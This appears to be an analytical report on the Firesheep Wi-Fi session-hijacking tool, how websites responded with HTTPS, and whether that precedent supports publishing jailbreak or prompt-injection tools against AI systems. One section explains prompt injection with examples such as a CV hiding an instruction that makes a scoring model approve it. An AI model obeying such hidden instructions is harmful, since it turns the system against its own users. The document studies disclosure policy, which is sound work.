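# Firesheep, HTTPS and the case for publishing jailbreak tools against AI systems

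## Background: the flaw, the fix and the ways to disclose

Firesheep was a free add-on for the Firefox web browser that let its user take over the logged-in accounts of other people on the same open Wi-Fi network. Security researchers Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher released it in October 2010. Specialists had long known about the attack, but many of the most popular websites had done nothing effective to prevent it. Large sites later fixed the flaw, and people who favour publishing attack tools (software that lets someone with little or no skill carry out an attack) often cite the episode as proof that publishing them works.

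The same argument now comes up about AI. People keep finding ways to bypass AI models' safeguards and to turn AI assistants against their users. Whoever finds one can report it privately to the company or publish a working attack. Does a public attack tool get a flaw fixed faster than a private report? If it did for websites in 2010, would it also do so for AI?

In this report, "the Firesheep precedent" is the claim behind the first question, that releasing a working attack tool made vendors fix a known flaw after earlier warnings had failed to. A vendor here is the company that runs or sells the product with the flaw, whether that product is a website, a software package or an AI system.

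### How a website remembers a user

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, does little to link one request from a browser to the next. Websites make that link with cookies, small pieces of text that a server gives to a browser and that the browser sends back with later requests. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the technical standard for cookies, describes the common arrangement, in which the server puts an identifier in the cookie and uses it to look up the session whenever the browser sends it back.

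When a user logs in with a name and password, the server checks them and replies with a session cookie. The browser then sends the cookie, instead of the password, with every later request. The server treats anyone who presents the cookie as that user.

Without encryption, the cookie crosses the network as readable text. On open Wi-Fi, every laptop in range can pick up the signal that carries it. This is why Butler (2010) described cookies as "basically shouted through the air" in *Firesheep*, the post announcing the tool. Session hijacking means copying someone's session cookie to act as that person on the site. The attacker neither learns nor needs the password.

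In 2010, most big sites encrypted the login page but not the rest of the session. *Firesheep, a day later*, a follow-up Butler wrote partly with Gallagher, put Facebook and Twitter in this group. Encryption protected the password at login, but the site then sent an unencrypted session cookie, which stood in for the password, repeatedly while the user stayed logged in. This was easy to miss. The security writer Bruce Schneier first advised his readers to force the authentication step over an encrypted connection, then added a note that the whole session needs encryption (Schneier, 2010).

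Users could do little about it. Logging out often deleted the cookie only from the user's browser, and the server kept accepting copies of it. Butler and Gallagher named Twitter and Amazon among the sites with this fault. Avoiding a vulnerable site did not protect users either, because many other pages carried a Facebook "Like" button, and a browser that loaded the button sent the Facebook cookie with the request.

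Much of the advice at the time was to avoid open Wi-Fi. Butler and Gallagher thought this blamed the wrong party, because an attacker on a password-protected network needs only one more step, and tools for that step had existed for years. A later web standard, *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, Jackson and Barth, 2012), supports them. It says that a nearby attacker may be able to eavesdrop on unencrypted connections whether or not the wireless network is secured, and gives Firesheep as an example of a tool for stealing cookies. The flaw was in the websites, and only they could properly fix it.

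### What HTTPS does

HTTPS is HTTP sent over an encrypted connection. It encrypts everything that passes between the browser and the site's servers, including cookies, and lets both ends detect tampering. An eavesdropper on the same network still receives the traffic but cannot read the cookie. Site-wide HTTPS encrypts every page and request, not only the login. Done properly, this fixes the flaw because the session cookie never crosses the network in readable form.

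A site that uses HTTPS should also mark its cookies as "Secure", which tells the browser to send them only over an encrypted connection. Some sites used HTTPS on every page but forgot the mark. If a user typed such a site's address without the "https" prefix, the browser sent one unencrypted request before the site redirected it to the encrypted version, and that request exposed the cookie. Butler and Gallagher found Dropbox making this mistake. Barth warned that without the mark, the protection of the encrypted channel is "largely moot".

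HSTS, which Hodges and colleagues standardised, deals with the first insecure request in another way. A site declares that browsers must contact it only over secure connections, and the browser then changes any insecure address for that site to a secure one before using it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced support for HSTS before Firesheep appeared, and its *Cooling Down the Firesheep* recommended HSTS to websites as a defence.

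The standard objection to encrypting everything was that it would slow a site down and require more servers. Esguerra, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered with Google's figures for Gmail. Turning on HTTPS for all users had required no additional machines. Encryption accounted for less than 1% of the processor load on user-facing servers and less than 2% of network overhead. Google has unusually good engineers, and Esguerra granted that the switch takes engineering work anywhere. But given these figures, it is hard to believe that hardware costs held back a company the size of Facebook.

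Butler and Gallagher (2010), in *Firesheep*, a set of slides from that December, argued that many companies had left the flaw unfixed for business reasons, not technical ones. They pointed out that HTTPS dated from 1994 and said companies had known of the problem and ignored it for years. If they were right, the vendors had a fix but lacked a reason to use it, and publicity could give them one. The precedent depends heavily on this, because publicity cannot supply a fix that nobody has invented. Whether the flaws of AI systems have a fix as complete as HTTPS is a separate question.

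### Whom to tell, when, and how much

Someone who finds a flaw has to choose whom to tell and when. In a private report, the finder tells only the vendor and sets no date for publication. The vendor can fix the flaw, put off fixing it or forget about it, and outsiders usually won't know which.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors, prefers this approach. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* notes that if the vendor does not respond, the finder may publish anyway once the proposed time runs out. CERT/CC dislikes the older name, "responsible disclosure", because it turns the discussion towards who is good and who is bad.

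Full disclosure means publishing a flaw, sometimes with a working tool, without waiting for the vendor to fix it. According to CERT/CC, the vendor typically gets no warning, or less than a day. The rationale is that customers who know about a flaw can demand action and consider the flaw when deciding what to buy. CERT/CC objects that quick publication, without review or any mitigation in place, exposes the public to attack.

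Official advice now supports coordinated disclosure, but not long secrecy. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) jointly with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The document tells vendors to set time frames for fixing and publishing flaws, and cautions that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk. Attackers may find the same flaw independently, and a secret is more likely to leak as more people share it.

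How much to publish is a separate choice, and it is the one that matters for Firesheep. Someone who finds a flaw can describe it in words, publish a "proof of concept" or release a finished attack tool. A proof of concept is a worked example showing that the attack succeeds, and it usually takes some expertise to use. The severity scale in CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* likewise has separate checks for public proof-of-concept code and for public products that simplify an attack.

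People who support disclosing a flaw may still oppose releasing a tool that exploits it. In *Releasing Firesheep*, a Network Computing columnist described himself as a long-standing advocate of full disclosure and thought session hijacking needed fixing. He downloaded and installed the add-on in three minutes, then hijacked his wife's Facebook session. He concluded that "releasing a tool my grandmother could use is irresponsible".

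Firesheep is an odd example of disclosure because it revealed almost nothing new. Butler said that people had talked the problem "to death". Earlier tools included Errata Security's Ferret and Hamster in 2007, Mike Perry's CookieMonster in 2008, and Azim Poonawala's FBController, aimed at Facebook, in 2009. According to Butler and Gallagher, very little changed after any of them, and the people who used them were mostly technical. Firesheep added a simple interface, with a sidebar of names and photographs that let the user log in as the person shown by double-clicking.

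That history makes Firesheep a narrower precedent than people usually suggest. People had already published working tools several times, so if Firesheep moved the vendors, the cause must have been its ease of use or the press attention that came with it. A tool for a well-known flaw also lets people carry out an attack they could not have managed before, but it teaches experts nothing new. Publishing a newly discovered flaw in an AI system may both enable novices and inform experts.

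### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack on AI systems matter for the comparison, and people often confuse them. A jailbreak is input that a user gives an AI model to make it do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. This makes it the nearest thing to a ready-made tool, because once someone publishes it, others can reuse it without understanding why it works.

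In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, turning the system against its own user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. This works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one run of text, and current models enforce no firm boundary between the two.

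The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, has complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Under his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somebody else. Cisco, however, summarising a classification by the US standards institute NIST, lists "direct prompt injection" as an attack technique, a label that overlaps with jailbreaking.

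The distinction matters because different people get hurt. In session hijacking, a stranger takes over the account of one of the site's users. Prompt injection also harms the product's user, as when the recruiter relied on the product and got a corrupted answer. The potential harm is greater when the AI system can act on the user's behalf, as in web browsers with a built-in AI agent. Willison quotes a warning from Brave, a browser company, that someone signed in to a bank or email account could lose money or private data just by asking such a browser to summarise a Reddit post.

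With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets what they asked for. Any harm falls on third parties, who may never have used the product. Cisco's summary describes this kind of misuse as aimed at outputs that could harm others. The split between harm to users and harm to others holds for most of the cases people worry about, with some exceptions. The hidden text also hurts the recruiter's other applicants, and a person in crisis might jailbreak a chatbot and be the one who gets hurt.

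This challenges the usual case for full disclosure, which assumes that the people at risk are customers. Facebook's users could see the danger, complain to Facebook, install a protective add-on or leave. The possible victims of a jailbreak have no account to close and nothing to install. A vendor may still act out of conscience or fear of regulators, lawsuits and bad press, but it mostly lacks direct pressure from customers who are themselves at risk. On this point, Firesheep looks like a much better guide to prompt injection than to jailbreaks.

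### What would count as evidence

If Firesheep shows that publishing an attack tool prompts fixes, sites should have started work on those fixes after its release. Gmail doesn't fit, because Google had moved it entirely to HTTPS earlier in 2010, before Firesheep existed. Announcement dates can also mislead, because converting a large site takes work. A company that announces the change a week after an attack tool appears had probably started before the tool came out.

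Comparing public release with quiet reporting is harder than it looks. Before Firesheep, years of public warnings had achieved little at the big social sites. But private reports that succeed tend to leave no trace, particularly when the vendor makes what CISA's guide calls a silent fix, repairing the flaw without mentioning it. Public releases make headlines whether or not they work, so anyone who judges by famous cases alone will overrate publicity.

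Other possible causes also need to be ruled out. Encryption was getting cheaper, browser makers were building support for HSTS, and campaigners were already pressing sites to switch to HTTPS. The best test would compare the sites on Firesheep's target list with similar sites that weren't. It would still be imperfect, because users could add new sites to the tool and any vendor that read the news could expect to be targeted next.

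The last consideration is the harm done between the tool's release and the fix. Butler proposed judging Firesheep by how many sites adopted proper security, with "true success" meaning that the tool no longer worked at all. That measures the benefit fairly but leaves out the people whose accounts strangers entered in the meantime. They are hard to count because a request with a stolen cookie looks much like one from the real user. Victims of jailbreaks are even harder to count because they may never learn that an AI model was involved. A tool could speed up a fix and still leave people worse off if enough of them were harmed before the fix arrived.

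## The Firesheep case: what was released and what the sites did

### The tools that came before

Gallagher wrote in his half of Butler's follow-up post that the earlier hijacking tools, from Ferret and Hamster to CookieMonster and FBController, "got their media hype, and then people forgot or didn't care". If he was right, these tools are the closest thing the case has to a control group, because they were public and exploited the same flaw, but the sites did not fix it.

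The best match is the oldest pair, Ferret and Hamster. Robert Graham of Errata Security demonstrated them at the Black Hat security conference in the summer of 2007 by getting into attendees' Gmail accounts. InternetNews, in *Wi-Fi SideJacking Opens Eyes at BlackHat*, called the tools "point-and-click" at the time, and Gallagher granted that geeks found them easy. Firesheep was easier still, but the gap was smaller than people tend to assume when they say it succeeded because only experts could work the earlier tools.

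Mike Perry, a volunteer for the anonymity network Tor, tried warnings first. In 2007 he told Google that typing "https" did not fully protect Gmail users, because Gmail had not marked its session cookie "Secure". He also posted the warning to Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws. In that post, *Active Gmail "Sidejacking"* (2007), he said he would rather work on Tor than release attacks, but that he might release one if Google and other sites kept ignoring the problem. Most of them were still ignoring it a year later. In *365-Day* (2008), the abstract of his August 2008 talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, Perry promised to release automated attack code two weeks after the talk. He explained in *Automated HTTPS Cookie Hijacking* (2008) that "nobody listened" without a tool and a demonstration.

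On 24 July 2008, 16 days before Perry's talk, Google gave Gmail users a setting to use HTTPS all the time, which Rideout (2008) announced in *Making security easier*. Graham's company, Errata Security, tested the setting and reported in *Google vs. SideJacking, round 7* (2008) that Gmail now marked the important cookie "Secure" and that Graham's attack no longer worked on an account with the setting on. Other Google services remained vulnerable, and the post itself was published through a hijacked session on the author's own Blogger account. In January 2010 Google turned HTTPS on for every Gmail user. Schillace (2010), in *Default https access for Gmail*, said the company had spent months studying the trade-off between security and speed.

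Google, which Perry had both told privately and pressed in public, is a big exception to "very little has changed." Neither Google post mentions a hijacking tool, so the link between Perry's pressure and Google's changes is an inference from the timing, though a fairly good one. SiliconANGLE's *Online services security report card* (2010) criticized Google for taking a year to act after the 2007 publicity, but credited it as one of the first to fix the problem.

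Perry had much less success with other companies. In iTnews' *Question time with reverse engineer, Mike Perry*, he said that only Google, Microsoft, Twitter and LinkedIn had answered him. LinkedIn indicated that it did not intend to encrypt profile editing or messages, because it considered the attack to be on the end user and not on its web application. Twitter and Microsoft had been in direct contact with a researcher about the flaw roughly two years before Firesheep, so they already knew about it when the tool was released.

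Of the earlier tools, only Ferret and Hamster are a close comparison to Firesheep. Gallagher listed CookieMonster as a 2008 release, but eWeek's *HTTPS Cookie-Hijacking Tool CookieMonster Gobbles Personal Data* reported that Perry had put off giving it to the general public. FBController did not capture anything, and Darknet's *FBController* (2009) warned that users had to supply the victim's cookie themselves. Ferret and Hamster came out three years before Firesheep, when Facebook was a far smaller site. They are some evidence that a public tool alone was not enough to make sites change, but they are only one case, and Gmail's change in 2008 makes even that case less clear.

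### Release and reception

Butler and Gallagher released Firesheep on 24 October 2010 at ToorCon, a hacker conference in San Diego. It was open source and ran on Windows and Mac OS X. Butler wrote that websites had ignored their responsibility to users for too long and that it was "time for everyone to demand a more secure web". He was trying to influence the companies through the public.

The December 2010 slides name 25 target sites, including Amazon, Facebook, Twitter, Yahoo, Flickr, Yelp, the New York Times and ToorCon's own website. In *Firesheep, three weeks later*, Butler and Gallagher described the list as a variety of sites they visited often, including some that needed special handling by the tool. They had not picked sites by size or by how badly the sites treated their users. Because the list reflects their own browsing, it leans towards services for programmers, such as GitHub,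 where developers store and share code, and the hosting company Slicehost. This affects the results, because those services turned out to be quick to respond.

People downloaded Firesheep more than 129,000 times in just over a day. Softpedia, in *GitHub Goes HTTPS Only*, reported over 500,000 downloads in the first week, and the December slides give 919,997. At one point "Firesheep" was the tenth-highest trending search on Google in the United States. Butler had at first expected moderate interest, then lowered his expectations after he found a series of earlier articles about the flaw that readers had basically ignored.

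Downloading Firesheep did not always give someone a working attack. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2010) tried it on three computers and two routers, captured only his own logins, and concluded that Butler had somewhat overstated the threat. He then added Graham's explanation that Macs could pick up everyone's traffic on the local access point, while on Windows it depended on the make of the wireless adapter, and some adapters showed users only their own traffic. One of Krebs's readers replied from a Starbucks that he had six Facebook accounts and a Hotmail inbox open in front of him. Krebs had not wanted to test the tool on strangers, so he had not tried it on an open coffee-shop network, where it worked best.

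The Electronic Frontier Foundation sided with Firesheep's developers. Esguerra said the group was already talking to some of the targeted companies and would write to more. Since the story broke, more than 50,000 people had installed the group's add-on HTTPS Everywhere, which requests encrypted connections where sites offer them. *New Firefox add-on exposes security problem for popular websites* (Guynn, 2010) reports that Twitter declined to comment on the tool. It also quotes Mozilla's Mike Beltzner, who stressed that Firesheep exploited a weakness in websites, not in Firefox.

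Meanwhile, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag Firesheep as a threat. In *Firesheep, a week later*, Butler called this censorship because the add-on did not harm the computer it ran on, which was a fair point. He suggested that Microsoft block the insecure websites instead. Flagging the tool was also awkward for Microsoft, because Hotmail was one of Firesheep's targets.

### What the sites did

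"The site fixed it" can mean that the site offered HTTPS as a setting, turned it on for everyone, or did either one correctly. Butler and Gallagher's slides give a standard for doing it correctly. The best fix combines site-wide HTTPS with cookies marked "Secure", HSTS (which makes browsers refuse insecure connections to the site) and no insecure content on the pages. A "good" fix encrypts the sensitive pages and requires a secure cookie for them. This stops an attacker who only listens to the connection, but a determined one who tampers with it may still get through.

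GitHub, which hosted Firesheep's code, including the part that targeted GitHub itself, was the first site to respond. On 26 October, two days after the release, it added a second cookie that browsers would send only over encrypted connections, and required it for access to private code and account settings. GitHub's *Sidejack Prevention* opens by naming Firesheep, which makes clear that the tool prompted the change. About a week later, GitHub's *Sidejack Prevention Phase 2* announced HTTPS for every request.

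GitHub got the second step wrong at first. Netcraft's *GitHub moves to SSL but remains Firesheepable* (2010) describes how the internet research company hijacked a session on the newly encrypted site because GitHub had not marked its session cookie as secure. Netcraft thought the change had undone the previous week's protection. GitHub then corrected the cookie. The company was competent and motivated and had a public tool to test against, but it still needed an outsider to point out the mistake. Anyone relying on announcements to count safe sites would have included GitHub slightly too early.

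Within three weeks, Butler and Gallagher heard of fixes at three more target sites: Dropbox, Slicehost and Pivotal Tracker, a project management service. That made only four of the 25 sites, and those four had an easier job than most. Dropbox and Slicehost already ran HTTPS on every page and had only failed to mark their cookies, and GitHub already required encryption for its sensitive pages. Hotmail, listed under its "live" address, announced an HTTPS setting in the same three weeks, but its 300 million or more users had to find it and switch it on, which Butler and Gallagher thought unlikely.

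The big social networks took much longer. Facebook announced its HTTPS setting on 26 January 2011, in a notice to developers by Rice (2011), *Building More Secure Applications for Users*. Twitter (2011) followed on 15 March. Twitter made HTTPS the default on 13 February 2012, according to eWeek's *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users* (2012). Facebook began switching its default in North America in November 2012, according to Schwartz's *Facebook Adopts Secure Web Pages By Default* (2012), and announced on 31 July 2013 that the switch was complete, in *Secure browsing by default* (2013). The table counts days from the release of Firesheep.

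| Site | Position at release | Offered site-wide HTTPS | Made it the default | Correctly done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gmail) | On for everyone | July 2008, before release | January 2010, before release | Yes for Gmail; some other Google services still leaked cookies in November 2010 |
| Dropbox, Slicehost | On for everyone, but with unmarked cookies | Before release | Before release | Within 3 weeks |
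| GitHub | Sensitive pages only | Early November 2010 (about 10 days) | Same date | After a correction to the cookie |
| Pivotal Tracker | Vulnerable | Unspecified fix within 3 weeks | Unclear | New sessions safe from Firesheep within 3 weeks |
| Hotmail | No site-wide HTTPS | November 2010 (within 3 weeks) | By November 2012 | Unclear |
| Facebook | Login only | 26 January 2011 (94 days) | 31 July 2013 (1,011 days) | Cookies marked by July 2013; HSTS still limited |
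| Twitter | Login only, unless the user typed "https" | 15 March 2011 (142 days) | 13 February 2012 (477 days) | Setting did not cover the mobile site in 2011 |

That accounts for eight of the 25. Butler and Gallagher reported no fixes at the other 17, though they relied on what people told them and may have missed some.

In the table, sites that had already done more of the work changed faster. Firesheep got results in days or weeks from companies that only needed to mark a cookie or extend encryption they already ran. Companies that had to convert a huge site offered HTTPS as an optional setting months after the tool's release and made HTTPS the default years after it. Twitter took 335 days to go from the setting to the default, and Facebook took 917.

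A setting is worth much less than a default. By Facebook's own figures, adoption reached about 35% before it began to move people over. The other 65% or so had no more protection than on the day Firesheep came out, and presumably many of them had never heard of the setting. Nor did the setting work well to begin with. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook Finally Adds HTTPS, but Still Broken* (2011) found on the day of the announcement that the option could not yet be switched on, and that a user who typed "https" by hand fell back to an insecure page, and leaked the cookie, on clicking any link. (Rice had said the rollout would take a few weeks.)

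Facebook's 2013 account makes a decent case that making HTTPS the default really was hard. Setting up an encrypted connection is slow for users thousands of miles from a data centre. A full handshake could add 600 milliseconds for a user in Jakarta, compared with about 40 in Vancouver, so Facebook built equipment around the world to shorten the trip. Outside developers also ran applications inside Facebook's pages. Browsers would not show an insecure application within a secure page, so every developer had to get a certificate and upgrade, and Facebook gave them 150 days to do it. Some mobile phones and carriers could not handle HTTPS properly.

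These obstacles are a more convincing explanation than the server costs that people usually cited in 2010. They explain why sites were slow to make HTTPS the default, but not why Facebook didn't even offer it as a setting before January 2011. A setting exposes only the users who choose it to slow pages and broken applications, and Gmail had offered one since 2008. Facebook probably could have protected its worried users much earlier but hadn't made it a priority. Firesheep may have changed that, but it wasn't the only pressure on Facebook by January. Prince (2011), in *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security*, linked the feature to a crackdown on dissidents in Tunisia.

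Even in 2013 Facebook fell short of Butler and Gallagher's best standard. It used HSTS only in part, because users could still opt out of HTTPS and some browsers needed an insecure hop when a user followed a link to another site. But it had marked its login cookies "Secure", which protected anyone using HTTPS from Firesheep. Butler's "true success" was the day the tool stopped working, and for Facebook that came about two years and nine months after he released it.

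### The argument over releasing it

The most careful critic was Mike Fratto, the Network Computing columnist who had hijacked his wife's session. He agreed with Butler about nearly everything except the decision to release Firesheep. He wrote that vendors put revenue above security and that full disclosure forces them to act responsibly. But he objected that "there is a victim here", and that the victim could do almost nothing. The protective add-ons worked on only some sites, and few people would install them.

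Fratto's model was Dan Kaminsky, who in 2008 had found a serious flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and had worked with vendors to prepare and install patches before the problem could spread. Fratto admitted the comparison was imperfect, since websites already knew about session hijacking and were ignoring it. Still, he predicted more hijacking and doubted that the sites would respond. He wrote, "I don't think any real good will come from this full disclosure."

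Fratto published on 25 October, and the last part of his prediction proved wrong the next day, when GitHub shipped its first fix. His worry about victims holds up better, particularly for Facebook's users, who were exposed to the tool for three months before Facebook offered even a setting to protect them.

The Harvard Crimson's student editors made a shorter version of the complaint in *A Woolly Decision* (2010). They approved of Butler's motive but said that the way he released the tool did damage and undermined his goal.

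Butler responded to the ethical criticism by asking to hear more about the ethics of companies that had knowingly left people at risk. Similar tools had existed for years, he wrote, so Facebook and Twitter could not claim they were unaware of the problem. He and Gallagher later added that each company's time to fix the problem had begun when it launched, not when Firesheep came out. Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation expressed a similar view in KQED's *Don't get hacked by Firesheep over open Wi-Fi*. He said that using the tool on people without their consent was unethical, but he would not blame its developers for that, and he wanted everyone to use the attention Firesheep had drawn to put pressure on site operators.

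This is a good answer to the question of who was most at fault, but it doesn't answer Fratto's question. Facebook can deserve most of the blame for the flaw, and a particular release can still cause hijackings that would not otherwise have happened. Butler addressed that directly in one place: "I reject the notion that something like Firesheep turns otherwise innocent people evil." But people don't have to be evil to hijack an account. A commenter on Schneier's blog ran the add-on at his office and reported, deadpan, that all his colleagues had "bizarrely" posted "Facebook sucks" at almost the same moment. He was presumably not evil, and he might never have bothered with Hamster.

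Perry had tried a middle course in 2007 and 2008. He told a vendor, warned the public, waited a year, announced that a tool was coming and then held it back a while longer. Gmail added its setting during that period, and *CookieMonster Can Steal HTTPS Cookies*, in Dark Reading, reported that Google's engineers were working with him on the remaining problems. Facebook and Amazon, both of which he had named, stayed open to the attack. Perry had more or less given the sites a deadline, and it worked on one company, which weakens the case that Butler should have set one. But a two-week warning backed by a finished tool as simple as Firesheep might have got GitHub, Dropbox and Slicehost fixed before strangers could use it, even if the sites already knew about the problem, as Butler argued.

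IAPP's *Experts browser add-on may be illegal* (2010), summarising a Computerworld report, said that Firesheep was legal but that using it on other people might break US federal wiretapping law. According to the lawyer Jonathan Gordon, one school of thought held that nobody can reasonably expect privacy on open Wi-Fi, and the other that people on a social network expect its privacy settings to apply. Butler thought it was nobody's business what software people ran on their own computers. He thought the proper question was whether it is legal to enter someone else's account without permission, and he expected that argument to go on for months or years.

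### Misuse and victims

The best first-hand account of Firesheep in use on strangers is by Gary LosHuertos, a software engineer who tried it in a large Starbucks near his New York apartment. Slashdot's *Herding Firesheep In NYC* (2010) discussed his experiment on 29 October, five days after the release. In an essay for CNNMoney (LosHuertos, 2010), he says five or six identities appeared in under a minute and between 20 and 40 in half an hour. He sent about 20 people a Facebook message from their own accounts, telling them where they were sitting, what the flaw was and how to avoid it.

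Most of the people LosHuertos warned seem to have disappeared from the network, but five came back. LosHuertos opened one man's Amazon page, noted something he had recently looked at, and sent him a second warning that mentioned his taste in music. That man then disappeared too. LosHuertos also sent each of the other four a second message, but they were still using Facebook 20 minutes later. LosHuertos called this "absolutely incomprehensible" and decided that the user's judgement would always be the weakest link in security.

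His numbers can be read more kindly. *Firesheep in Use* (Schneier, 2011) linked to an article on the tool in action, and a commenter there calculated that if only five of 20 remained, three quarters had taken the advice, which he thought was pretty good. The commenter also suggested that people often close update warnings and know that malware can pose as security software. Commenters on Slashdot also questioned whether the four were being foolish. One said that a café customer was more likely to lose a laptop to a thief than an account to an eavesdropper. Another replied that spam and phishing had also been rare until someone automated them.

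Even a personal warning sent from inside the victim's own account did not persuade everyone to act. Together with Facebook's 35%, this suggests that frightening users protects some of them but leaves many exposed. If Firesheep helped the rest, it did so by getting companies to change the default.

Jonty Wareing soon built on the idea with Idiocy, a program of fewer than 130 lines that hijacked any Twitter session it found and posted a warning in the victim's name. He called it a "warning shot" in eWeek's *New Twitter Session Hijacking Tool Follows Firesheep*, and argued that educating people was the only option left because most sites would not adopt encryption any time soon. About a week after Firesheep's release, Butler searched Twitter for Idiocy's warning and found fewer than a dozen posts. He thought the warning might be useful, but pointed out that Twitter users had no secure way to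 use the site without a third-party tool.

More troubling for defenders of the release, people wrote and posted add-ons that extended Firesheep to new sites, and a commenter on Krebs's article advertised a paper on making it work on networks where the original failed. Because Butler had made the tool open source, others could strengthen it without asking him.

The best-known possible victim was the actor Ashton Kutcher. On 2 March 2011, while he was at the TED conference in California, someone posted two messages from his Twitter account. The first, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ashton Kutcher's Twitter account gets hacked, Punk'd, at TED Conference* (2011), included the line "Dude, where's my SSL?" (SSL is the older name for the encryption in HTTPS). The second dedicated the stunt to young protesters around the world. According to The Register's *Firesheep hack catches out Mr Demi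 Moore* (2011), the intruder had "probably" used Firesheep, but Kutcher might have staged the whole thing.

Twitter's public relations account replied that Kutcher should have typed "https" in front of the address, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ashton Kutcher Meets Firesheep, Twitter Hacked* (2011). Thirteen days after the incident, Twitter introduced a setting that made this unnecessary. Adweek's *Twitter Makes Secured Connection More Permanent* linked the setting to the incident, which was a considerable embarrassment because Kutcher's account had 6.4 million followers.

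There are few other reports of misuse in 2011. The article that Schneier linked in June of that year is probably an older account of LosHuertos's evening at Starbucks. A reader noted that its author had written it about six months earlier, and the details in the comments match that evening. In most of the remaining reports, people describe pranks they played themselves, or accounts they could see but say they left alone. None of these reports documents a theft of money.

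That is weak reassurance, since someone who used Firesheep to steal would be unlikely to describe it to CNNMoney readers. No one seems to have published a count or serious estimate of victims. The download figure can't substitute for one, given the hardware problems Krebs ran into and the many people who only tested their own accounts. If one download in a hundred had led to one stranger's account being hijacked, about 9,200 people would have been affected by December 2010, but the public record can't confirm or rule out that number.

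## How much of the move to HTTPS was due to Firesheep?

Firesheep clearly got GitHub to act, and probably a few of the other target sites too. But other causes better explain the wider web's move to HTTPS. In 2010 most big sites encrypted little beyond the login page, whereas browsers now load nearly every public page over HTTPS. Much of that growth came five or more years after Firesheep.

### The growth of HTTPS since 2010

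None of the main public measurements of HTTPS use seems to go back far enough to show whether it jumped in the months after October 2010, when Firesheep came out. The earliest comes from a large European internet provider. APNIC's *The Cost of The “S” in HTTPS* (2014), which reviews a paper on the data, reports that HTTPS rose from about 18% of connections to about 45% over roughly three years, and attributes a jump in April 2013 to Facebook and YouTube.

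Later figures mostly come from browsers. Google's *Transparency Report* has data since early 2015 on the pages loaded by Chrome users who agree to share usage statistics, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) brought that series up to date. Mozilla's *SSL Ratios* describes a similar dataset for Firefox. The Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit that runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, uses the Firefox numbers in ISRG's *10 years* (2025). The best source on websites themselves is *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), which tested whether sites sent visitors to HTTPS by default.

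| What the series counts | Early figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections at a European internet provider | About 18% (around 2011–12) | About 45% (2014) | APNIC |
| Web traffic by volume on a Japanese network link | About 20% (January 2014) | About 40% (January 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| Pages loaded in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (around 2020, flat since) | Thompson and colleagues |
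| Pages loaded in Firefox, worldwide | Below 30% (mid-2010s) | About 80% (five years or so later, flat since) | ISRG |
| Default HTTPS among 100 top sites not owned by Google | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| Default HTTPS among about a million sites | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |

These rows do not form a single curve. Even the share of pages loaded over HTTPS depends on how people browse. In an example from Felt and colleagues, one person searches on Google, which uses HTTPS, and opens nine unencrypted results in separate tabs, so 10% of the page loads are encrypted. Another person opens the same results in a single window and goes back to Google between them, which raises the figure to 50%, although both people saw the same sites in the same order. The share of time spent on HTTPS pages is less sensitive to such habits.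 Google (2016) reported that Chrome's desktop users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS and spent two thirds of their time on such pages.

The gap between Chrome and Firefox is also hard to explain. ISRG suspects that much of the remaining unencrypted traffic comes from organisations' internal sites. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Chrome on Windows reaches 95% with internal sites included.

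Browser figures make HTTPS adoption look more widespread than it was, because people spend so much time on a few giant sites. Counts of websites give much less support to the idea that Firesheep forced sites to adopt it. In April 2016, five and a half years after Firesheep, only one site in twenty on the long list used HTTPS by default, and about one in four of the top 100 did. Some of the sites that didn't had no accounts worth hijacking, but the New York Times was on Firesheep's target list, and the announcement of its move to HTTPS that Felt and colleagues cite dates from January 2017.

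The top sites then switched quickly. Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* reports that 71 of the top 100 used HTTPS by default later in 2017, and Mozilla's figures for 2018 put the number at 81. More of the top 100 switched between 2016 and 2018 than in all the years before.

### The cost of encryption

Four months before Firesheep, a Google engineer tried to dispel the idea that HTTPS needed a lot of computing power. The main point of ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), the write-up of a conference talk, was that encryption was "not computationally expensive any more". It gave the Gmail figures that Esguerra later quoted, and said that one core of a modern processor could set up 1,500 encrypted connections a second.

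Many people still believed otherwise. *Firesheep killed HTTP long live HTTPS* (2010), a blog post from the week of the release, said a company securing its site would need two or three times as many web servers, or much faster ones. The post was promoting a brand of server, so its author had some reason to exaggerate the problem. In 2008, someone on a mailing list for network operators had predicted that Gmail would find full-time encryption "challenging and painful" once it had as many users as Yahoo (see the reply by Giagnocavo, 2008). Google's figures were good evidence against that prediction, at least for a company with Google's engineers.

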